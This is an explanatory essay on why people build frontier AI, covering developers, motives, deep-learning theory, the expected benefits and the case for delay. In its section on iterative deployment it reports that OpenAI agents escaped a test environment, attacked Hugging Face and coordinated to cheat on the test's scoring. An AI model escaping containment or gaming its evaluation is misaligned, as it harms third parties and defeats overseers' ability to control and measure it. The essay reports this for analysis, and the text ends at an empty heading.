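# Why researchers build more capable AI, and whether frontier AI is valued beyond its performance

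## Who builds frontier AI, and what kinds of reason they give

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task with one trained model, while a narrow system might only play chess. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on general-purpose systems. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading ones. The people who do the work say that the problem fascinates them, that the results could do great good, that somebody else would build it anyway, or that the job is a good one. Other people with the same training refuse the work or argue for slowing it.

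Definitions of frontier AI differ slightly in scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat it as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group of mainly Chinese researchers, uses a wider definition that also includes specialised models, as well as robots and agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) that run on general or specialised models. This definition sets no threshold for model size or training compute (the computing power used to make a model), and what it covers changes as the technology does.

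On either definition, a company that leaves its best model unchanged can drop off the frontier within months, so it has to keep spending to stay there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

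### The developers in late 2026

The three leading AI developers in November 2026 were the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. All three released new flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and three Google models in the Gemini 4 line to between 10 and 18 November.

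Which company leads depends on the week and the index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which both companies cite. Later that month, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that their best public models tied at about 174 on Epoch's index.

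Other companies could be added to these three, though their inclusion is more arguable. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that works on AI safety, graded nine leading companies on their safety practices in July 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists the other six as Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Several of these six publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, so these companies are not far behind the first three.

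Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 models between them in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks of that period, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala. OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. The total overstates how often the frontier moves, because many of the 44 are light, cheap models for routine work.

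Apple, Microsoft and Amazon are among the richest technology companies, but MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an investor's newsletter, points out that none of them appears among the leading model developers on the Artificial Analysis index. Microsoft is absent even though it had access to OpenAI's intellectual property, yet $24.1 billion of its revenue in the 2026 financial year came from OpenAI. A company with ample money can therefore choose to supply the builders instead of joining them, so it is worth asking why others build.

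### From university groups to companies

University groups still produced most of the best-performing models around 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large datasets) began to dominate the field. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) tracked 173 notable language and vision models over seven decades and found that this had reversed by 2022, when industry teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and academic teams produced two.

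Computing power accounts for much of the reversal. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) estimates that the compute behind large-scale AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold in about a decade. Over the same period, the academic share of the most compute-intensive results fell steadily. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that teams made up only of industry researchers trained around 81% of large-scale models in 2022. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its makers had access to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputers but still used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial model. Universities could rarely afford enough specialised chips, and running thousands of them together also takes particular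 engineering skills.

Industry's share of notable AI models was higher again in 2025, the latest year available, at 91.6% (87 of 95), according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Universities working alone produced one model, universities and companies together produced five, and other bodies produced two. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

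Stanford HAI takes its data from Epoch AI, whose staff pick notable models by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation counts, and it warns that the dataset does not include every model. Selecting for state-of-the-art results favours developers who can afford the most compute. The 81% and 91.6% figures also come from different selections of models, so the difference between them does not measure a trend. Both figures measure who makes prominent systems, not who has the ideas, and much academic research needs little compute.

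Even so, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of scientific norms in the field, concludes that academia is no longer the main force behind the technology. It links this change to researchers moving into companies and to the field pursuing a narrower range of topics.

Keep the Future Human, an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), argues that the reasons for AI research changed along with the researchers' employers. On its account, curiosity and a wish to understand intelligence drove the research until about five years ago. Researchers who had to say what it was for would vaguely list new medicines, new materials and better processes. Then large companies turned the field into a business of engineering and products, and researchers lost control of its direction.

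That is a campaigner's sketch, not based on a survey of researchers, and it puts the change rather late, since industry already dominated large-scale training from 2017, according to the figures in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. The essay is more useful on the companies' motives. It argues that they speak openly of productivity for society and profit for themselves, but much less openly of the largest prize, which is selling a replacement for human workers in a world economy of about $100 trillion. It adds that governments have military reasons which they seldom state. These unstated reasons are the essay's inference. A company's reasons can also differ from those of its staff, and a company that mainly seeks profit may employ researchers who care mostly about theorems.

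### Motive, justification and incentive

A hypothetical researcher at one of these companies enjoys the mathematics of training large networks and earns ten times a professor's salary. When a friend asks whether the work is dangerous, she answers that a rival would do it anyway.

Her enjoyment is a **motive** if it moves her to do the work. Her remark about the rival is a **justification**, a reason someone gives to show that the work is permissible or good, whether or not it moves them. The salary is an **incentive**, a reward or penalty that an institution attaches to a choice. Promotion and access to computing power are also incentives.

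People often confuse a researcher's motive with the justification for her work, which leads to bad arguments both for and against it. Suppose a researcher defends her work by pointing to a rival, but the rival shuts down and she carries on exactly as before. Then the rival was never her motive. Her defence may still have been sound while the rival existed, because it depended on the facts about rivals and not on her psychology. Likewise, a critic who points to her salary hasn't shown that the work is wrong, and a sincere love of mathematics doesn't make the work safe.

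Incentives don't separate cleanly from the other two kinds of reason. A salary becomes a motive only if it moves the person offered it. An incentive can also work indirectly, by affecting where a curious person does research. If the chips she needs for her experiments are in company data centres, then curiosity and the company's offer both give her reason to work there.

The mathematics, the rival and the money all give her reason to stay in her current job, so her staying cannot show which of them keeps her there. Inferring motives from behaviour requires cases where these reasons favour different choices, such as an offer from a university with the same problems and computing power but a tenth of the pay, or from a company that pays as well for work she finds dull.

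### The range of possible reasons

The possible motives for building frontier AI are more varied than public statements suggest. One informal list, which grew out of an online forum discussion about why anyone tries to make AGI, has about forty entries, most of which fall into four groups.

| Family | Possible reasons for trying to build AGI |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | The problem is absorbing; it would be interesting to watch such a machine work; building a mind might be a way to understand minds, one's own included |
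| Benefit | An end to scarcity; longer lives; faster science; a general tool for whatever else people want to do |
| Inevitability | Someone will build it, and whoever is first gets a say in what follows, a means of defence and perhaps the power to stop worse actors |
| Career | Pay, or the plain need for a job; prestige; the company of people who do the work; an employer who has promised AGI to investors |

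These categories are rough. A wish to beat another country could go under inevitability or under something closer to rivalry for its own sake. Building AGI to learn how to make it safe fits under both curiosity and benefit. Some reasons fit no category: a wish for power over others, the hope of bringing back the dead, a belief that machines would lead happier lives than people do, and a desire for human extinction.

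The list is conjecture. Its contributors wrote down reasons that might motivate a person, but nobody surveyed researchers to find out how common each one is. Even a count would not show which motives lead to the most progress, because researchers do not contribute equally. Prestige might be the most common motive while a small number of very curious people produce most of the advances, or the reverse might be true.

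### A premium beyond performance

Suppose two AI systems score the same on every test that matters to a buyer, run equally fast and fail equally often, but the buyer still pays more for one of them. The extra amount is a premium beyond performance. The term covers any part of a price, a salary or a company's valuation that measured performance does not explain. If the premium depends on who made the system, it is a builder premium.

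TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $4.50. This nearly ninefold difference doesn't show that buyers pay a premium beyond performance, because the more expensive models may simply do better work. Parekh finds that Anthropic and OpenAI tie on Epoch's index and on top list price, and are close in value, at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion. That doesn't rule out a premium either, since both could carry the same one over everyone behind them.

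A desire for useful performance alone would not explain the effort companies put into being first. By Epoch's average, a model comparable to the best closed one becomes available to download after about four months, so a company that needed only today's best capabilities could wait. Companies spend enormous sums to avoid that wait. Perhaps they value being at the frontier itself, whether for the standing it brings or the satisfaction of getting there.

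The newsletter MBI Deep Dives gives a more commercial explanation. It observes that founders lead almost all the top developers, with a partial exception in Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders keep control without running it. It takes the founders' main motive to be "relevance". Its argument is about money, though the word suggests status. Frontier models may open up products and revenue that companies further back cannot reach, and founders have the voting control and the goodwill to bet on a payoff that nobody can calculate. On this reading, the extra spending buys a chance at future performance and profit. The newsletter concedes that this explanation can't be tested, because nobody can observe what Apple, Microsoft and Amazon would do if their founders still led them.

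Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company is building its own "frontier" model to lower costs, control what the model is good at, and have some control over speed. Amazon is an unusual case because none of these reasons requires a model that leads the field. MBI Deep Dives suspects that Jassy uses the word "frontier" more loosely than most people do, in which case the label appeals even to a company that doesn't need a leading model.

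## Mathematical and scientific curiosity as a reason to build

People who build AI out of curiosity usually think that intelligence is one of the deepest open problems in science, and that building an intelligent machine is a way to work on it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, described its mission to a Royal Society audience in 2015: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). The first step can attract a scientist even without the benefits promised in the second.

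Engineers have often made something work before anyone could explain it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the steam engine, which helped motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. Experiments with aeroplanes led to a theory of flight that also improved our understanding of birds. Simon, Kunin and their colleagues, most of them at US universities and research institutes, hope that the principles of artificial networks will similarly help explain biological intelligence.

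They also find deep learning unusually convenient to study. A researcher can write down the network, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every number inside the network at every training step. But these parts interact in complicated ways, and engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. A mathematician who enters the field therefore gets repeatable experiments and some basic facts that nobody has fully explained, two of which need little more than school algebra.

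### Why networks with too many parameters still generalise

Neural networks often do well on new data even when they have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. This runs against classical statistics, where having too many parameters is considered a risk because a very flexible model can fit every training example exactly, including the errors, and then do badly on new data. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the expected pattern as a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises again.

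The points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) show why this is odd. The line y = x, the curve y = x³ and any weighted average of the two pass through all three points. A cubic has four coefficients, so three points cannot determine which curve is right. The choice matters because at x = 2 the line predicts 2 and the cubic predicts 8.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for preferring simple solutions without forbidding complicated ones. He keeps all the coefficients but penalises the higher powers of x more heavily. One version multiplies the square of the coefficient on xʲ by γʲ, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10, the line has a penalty of 10 and the cubic a penalty of 1,000. The cubic with the lowest penalty that passes through all three points is very nearly the line, and it predicts about 2.06 at x = 2. The spare coefficient does almost no harm and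 remains available if it is needed to fit later data.

The same idea yields a guarantee. For errors measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and P is the weight the statistician gave this trained model before seeing the data. If shorter descriptions get more weight, log(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the model's compressed size in bits. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With a million examples, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits has an expected error at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. If the network only compresses to 10 million bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

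Engineers do not usually write Wilson's penalty into a network, so the preference for simple solutions must come from something else. Increasing a model's size seems to help. As models grow, error on new data often spikes near the size at which they can just fit their training data exactly, then falls a second time, a pattern researchers call double descent. One intuition is that a model at this threshold has very few ways to fit the data, noise included, while a much larger model has many, and training can find a smooth one.

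Theorists describe this in several ways. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, treat double descent as a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water freezing. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes two other lines of theory. One shows that an infinitely wide network behaves during training like a much simpler method with fixed mathematics, which helps explain why training succeeds. The other shows that fitting the data exactly in linear regression can be harmless if the inputs vary in enough different directions. Real networks have finite width and are not linear, so neither result settles the question. Wilson thinks there was less mystery here than people supposed, and that theorists had the right tools decades ago.

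### Why loss falls as a power law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute (or data, or model size), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, A sets the scale and α is the exponent. Suppose that the floor is 1.5, A is 2 and α is 0.1, with C counted in multiples of a first training run. These numbers are invented, but a small exponent is typical of language models.

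| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | |
| 10 | 3.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor, and halving that distance takes 1,024 times the compute. A thousandfold increase raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from about 3% to about 8%.

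On logarithmic axes, the gap between the loss and its floor falls in a straight line with slope −α. Nobody designed networks to behave this way, but the line stays straight over many orders of magnitude, for images as well as text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines why the curve is a power law and what sets the exponent.

A popular explanation for why loss falls as a power law is that the data already follows one. Suppose that the kth most common pattern in a language has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and that a model learns the most common patterns first. Once it has learned n of them, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/n^a. The loss then falls as a power law in n, with an exponent a that is set by the language rather than the network.

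*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) looks for the cause inside the network. Language models use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. As those probabilities become concentrated on a few options, the signal that drives learning weakens as a power law. In the paper's toy models, the loss fell with an exponent of 1/3, so using eight times as much data halved the loss.

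The two explanations make different predictions. If the exponent comes from the data, different data should change the slope of the line. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the slope stays fixed, and that changes to the data or the architecture only move the line up or down. That hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the warning in *From Approximation to Emergence* that slopes differ between experimental regimes. The answer also has commercial value, since with a steeper slope, every later increase in compute would improve the model more.

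### What researchers say moves them

Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, was working at Google when he met the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the same Royal Society event in 2015. Hinton told him that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. According to The New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He was admitting a motive without trying to justify the work, though years later he fell back on the thought that somebody else would have done it. He also did not expect AI before 2070, so the discoveries may have felt much closer than most of the danger.

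The magazine likened this to a phrase of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The phrase comes from the 1954 hearing over his security clearance, reprinted in part in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002). In October 1949, a committee chaired by Oppenheimer had advised the US government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. He testified that its members objected to the weapon itself and did not claim that it was infeasible. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, said that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles.

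By 1951 physicists, above all Edward Teller, had found much better designs. Oppenheimer said he found it hard to imagine the report having the same tone if the committee had known about them in 1949. He said that when scientists find something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and debate its use only after it works. He added that the committee's later reports never mentioned the moral issues again.

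In context, Oppenheimer's line is more troubling than the remark about scientific enthusiasm that people often take it for, because a good design seems to have weakened an objection that had never depended on the quality of the design. The line isn't clear evidence of that, because Oppenheimer also thought that better technical knowledge would have convinced the committee that keeping the weapon from the Soviet Union was almost hopeless, which is a separate reason to go ahead.

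Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes some mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups that specialise in mathematical AI. Ken Ono, a number theorist, took leave from the University of Virginia to join one such start-up, Axiom Math. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalls feeling low in the summer of 2025 after he found that a model had learned the literature of his field. He asked himself whether he would serve science better by writing 20 more papers for specialists or by joining in. He now writes internal papers that explain to engineers how mathematicians work. His salary is about what it was at Virginia, though he also holds shares in the company.

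Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, on the day he received the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics. The reason he gave was AI safety, not curiosity. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that he considers safety the most important issue of our time and a machine-learning lab the best place to work on it. One of the questions he wants to answer is interesting as well as urgent. According to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, he wants to know how to prove mathematically that AI systems are not secretly scheming.

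According to the profile, anyone who has met a mathematician knows that money isn't their main motivation. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, is less sure in his blog post *Requiem for a Field?*. He notes that OpenAI can pay far more than a university, and that AI is making competitive problem-solving less attractive to the people who enjoyed it. These cases aren't a representative sample of researchers, and journalists are more likely to interview a Fields medallist than an engineer with only a mild interest in the work.

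### Whether curiosity requires larger systems

Curiosity explains why someone would enter the field, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would want the largest model available. Wilson reproduces double descent and harmless overfitting with simple linear models, and the 1/3 exponent came from toy models. Small networks are often better for studying learning, since a researcher can train them hundreds of times and change one thing each time. If curiosity about learning were the only motive, many more people might be content with theory and experiments that run on a modest computer.

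The best reply is that some phenomena appear only at scale. Researchers can see whether a power law holds over many orders of magnitude only by training models across that range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* concedes that it is unclear how well simplified settings represent the way real language models scale. Simon and colleagues observe that different systems have increasingly shown common patterns as the field has scaled up, and they expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Even Wilson considers the way networks learn their own representations of data relatively distinctive to deep learning.

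Mathematical ability is another example. Three years ago the leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A person curious about how a machine could do that can't find out by studying a cubic. The example shows that capable systems are worth studying, but it doesn't show that size alone made them capable, because other things also changed in those three years.

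This reply is a better reason to study large models than to race to build the next one. A researcher could wait the four months or so that open-weight models take to catch up. She would miss some things, because she could not learn from the finished weights how training went, but four months is a short delay in studying the nature of intelligence.

In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman said that truth and beauty matter when a mathematician steps back, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." He was talking about mathematics, but the same drive would explain a preference for frontier AI much better than a wish to understand would, because a discovery loses its value to a competitor once someone else has made it.

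A wish to understand might even be a reason not to build more capable systems. In a July 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a machine may soon prove a major result that no human can understand or explain. Understanding AI pairs this warning with William Thurston's account of his early career, when he proved many theorems in a subject called foliations, explained his ideas poorly, and saw other mathematicians leave the field. He concluded that people want personal understanding more than answers. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, is more hopeful. He imagines a library of every proof, with guides who can explain them, and thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and get straight to work.

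### Freedom of inquiry and its limits

A sincere love of discovery doesn't justify putting other people at risk. The usual defence is freedom of inquiry, the principle that people should be free to investigate whatever they like without first having to prove that a question is safe or useful.

Part of the argument is that nobody can foresee where research will lead. An official who wanted to ban dangerous physics in 1933 would not have known which research to ban. That year Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The New Yorker recounts that Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

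The other part is distrust of whoever would impose a ban. One allegation at Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing, which he denied, was that he had kept people from working on the hydrogen bomb. The historian Priscilla McMillan, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, wrote that the hearing undermined respect for independent scientific thinking when the country badly needed it. On this view, scientists need protection when they argue against a project as well as when they pursue one.

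Rutherford's mistake is also a reason for caution. If a leading expert cannot foresee the uses of his own discovery, he can't assure others that it is harmless. Scientists already accept limits for this reason, mostly on what they do and seldom on what they ask. A doctor may wonder how a disease progresses without treatment, but she may not withhold treatment from patients without their consent to find out. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of their work on genes, and agreed to continue most of it under containment rules. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft later chose the same place for a meeting of AI researchers on long-term risks. Most of them thought the danger was remote and preferred to concentrate on nearer concerns.

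By that standard, freedom of inquiry protects nearly all of the theory in this section, since work such as fitting a polynomial endangers nobody. It is a much weaker defense of building frontier systems, which can affect people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), a Hungarian report on Tsimerman's move, notes that an OpenAI agent capable of hacking had escaped shortly before he received his medal.

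A builder can answer that containment is possible here as well, and that the right response to a hazardous experiment is to run it more carefully. Tsimerman himself proposes precautions of this kind. He wants test procedures that prevent a model from carrying out certain operations until other conditions are met, and he wants government and international bodies to examine every model before release. He admits that the test procedures are much easier to describe than to build.

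## The expected benefits as a reason to build

The prospect of curing people's diseases might justify putting them at risk in a way that curiosity doesn't. Many builders of frontier AI think more capable systems would do so much good that it would be wrong not to build them. For some, this is a motive as well as a justification. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, began his career as a biologist looking for better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work.

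### Medicine, abundance and the cost of delay

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) expects AI to bring rapid progress in biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and the search for meaning. His most specific prediction is for biology, where he thinks AI could compress the progress that human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), an admiring blog post from the same month, quotes the passage in full.

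The prediction depends on the ability to copy a trained model. A biologist takes decades to train, and the supply of biologists is limited. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. If each copy were as good as a leading scientist, a shortage of scientists would no longer hold research back. The same reasoning leads to predictions of material abundance, since copies that can do research could also design factories and run businesses. Elon Musk speaks of a "universal high income". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2026 that "we are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish", according to a syndicated article that NDTV published that September. Demis Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else depends on the same idea.

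If the prediction is right, more people will die if the research is delayed. Suppose that a disease kills half a million people a year and that human researchers would need 30 years to cure it. Research that goes ten times as fast would find the cure in 3 years and save 13.5 million people. For every year that the faster research starts late, another half a million die. Nobody can name these people in advance, so discussions of risk can easily leave them out, but their deaths are as real as those of accident victims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago.

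How much AI would speed up medicine is very uncertain. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, summarises a panel's forecasts for 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs, and the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. Even 50% wouldn't show that medicine had sped up tenfold, because a company can use AI to discover a drug that chemists would have found anyway. Drugs also need trials in people, which can take years however quickly a model designed the molecule. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that 97.6% of 250 survey respondents expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that these were forecasts and that nobody had measured a speed-up.

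Medicine also may not need frontier AI. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but can't hold a conversation or write a program. Someone who cares only about curing diseases could build more systems like it and avoid most of the dangers of general ones. Builders of general systems can reply that predicting a protein's shape is one small part of making a drug, and that they want help with the rest, including the parts nobody has thought of yet. That's a reasonable reply, though it assumes that a general system will be good at the rest.

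Finally, not everyone who would bear the risk accepts it in exchange for the expected benefits. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on researchers' fears, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Even if the public is wrong about this, that would not mean it had consented to the risk.

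### Building dangerous systems to make them safe

Some builders also claim that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. This claim doesn't depend on the promises about medicine. NDTV's article compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space.

OpenAI follows a policy called iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches what goes wrong when people use it, and fixes the problems in the next one. Millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers miss. Gradual releases also give the public and governments some time to adapt, which they wouldn't get if a company kept its models secret for years and then released a far more powerful one.

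Iterative deployment works only if the damage from each model is small enough to recover from and the faults of one model resemble those of the next. Otherwise, according to NDTV's article, it is like walking as close as possible to the edge of a cliff to see what the jump looks like. It also does not address accidents before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it.

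The attack is both evidence for the wider claim and a warning about it. Theorists had long worried that AI systems would pursue a score instead of the task it was meant to measure, but the 70,000 messages in which real agents organised themselves to do this could not have come from theory. Safety researchers can learn a lot from those messages.

But safety research, like curiosity, is a better reason to study the best existing model than to build its successor. A researcher may need permission to retrain that model or look inside it, but she doesn't need a more capable one. Amodei's own September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, supports this objection. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, which suggests that safety researchers can keep learning from them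 without hurrying to build new ones. He thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

One reply to calls for a pause is that researchers can learn little about strong AI systems from weak ones. When critics called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Researchers would have spent the pause studying systems that lacked the faults they most needed to understand. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he compared studying the alignment risks of those models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

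This is a good defence of having built the models of 2024 and 2025, but a weaker one of building the next ones at full speed. Amodei describes the situation now as "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, since current systems provide much more evidence about their own failures. A defender of building could say that today's models may one day look like bacteria too. If so, researchers will eventually have to build stronger systems to understand them, but that doesn't mean they should do it before learning what they can from the present ones. Researchers could test how much the present ones teach by writing down what their study of the current model predicts about its successor, then checking how often the predictions come true. If the predictions nearly always failed, the case that only building teaches anything would be stronger.

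Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this kind of argument to explain why he stays. He puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. This reason justifies his own job much better than the work of colleagues who make the models more capable.

### A worked example of delay

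The value of delaying an advanced AI system depends on how many people the delay would harm and how much safer it would make the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system would prevent 10 million deaths in every year after it arrives. Building it now would carry a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. If its builders waited a year and spent the time on safety research, the chance would fall to 4%.

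Waiting costs 10 million lives. It also removes one percentage point of risk, and 1% of 8 billion is 80 million, so waiting saves 80 million lives on average. The delay is worth it, even for someone who cares a great deal about the sick. In general, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if

Δp × N > B

where Δp is the fall in the chance of catastrophe that the year brings about, N is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and B is the number of deaths the system would have prevented that year. With these numbers, the delay breaks even when Δp is 0.125 percentage points, or one chance in 800.

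The original 5% risk doesn't appear in the formula. If the risk were 20% and a year's work did nothing to reduce it, waiting a year would only lead to more deaths. The level of risk matters for deciding whether to build the system at all. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Given a 95% chance that this doesn't happen, the system would have to prevent 10 million deaths a year for about 42 years to make up for them.

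Safety research probably gets harder as researchers solve the easier problems. The table below is based on the assumption that each year of delay removes half as much risk as the year before.

| Year of delay | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Deaths caused by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 point | 80 million | 10 million |
| Second | 0.5 points | 40 million | 10 million |
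| Third | 0.25 points | 20 million | 10 million |
| Fourth | 0.125 points | 10 million | 10 million |
| Fifth | 0.0625 points | 5 million | 10 million |

On these assumptions, the builders should wait three years. A fourth year would make no difference, and any delay beyond that would allow more deaths than it could be expected to prevent. If the system could instead prevent 60 million deaths a year, roughly the number of people who now die of all causes, only the first year of delay would be worthwhile. If the catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing, counting those people would make N much larger and justify a longer delay.

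Still, the most important assumption is how much safer each year of waiting makes the system, because it could plausibly be anything from several points to nothing. It could even be negative, if a less careful developer used the year to take the lead. Amodei's change of mind between 2023 and 2026 makes sense in these terms. He was no less hopeful about medicine, but he had come to think that a year of delay would improve safety much more than it would have in 2023.

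People who all want some delay still disagree about this assumption. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Lifland would expect the second column of the table to shrink much more slowly.

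The example may overstate the harm of delay in two ways. Doctors and scientists could go on using current models during a delay, so people would miss only the extra good that the next model would have done. Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what builders and governments do. A company could lower it by training more carefully or by looking inside its models more closely, and some of that might not take extra time.

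### What AI researchers expect on balance

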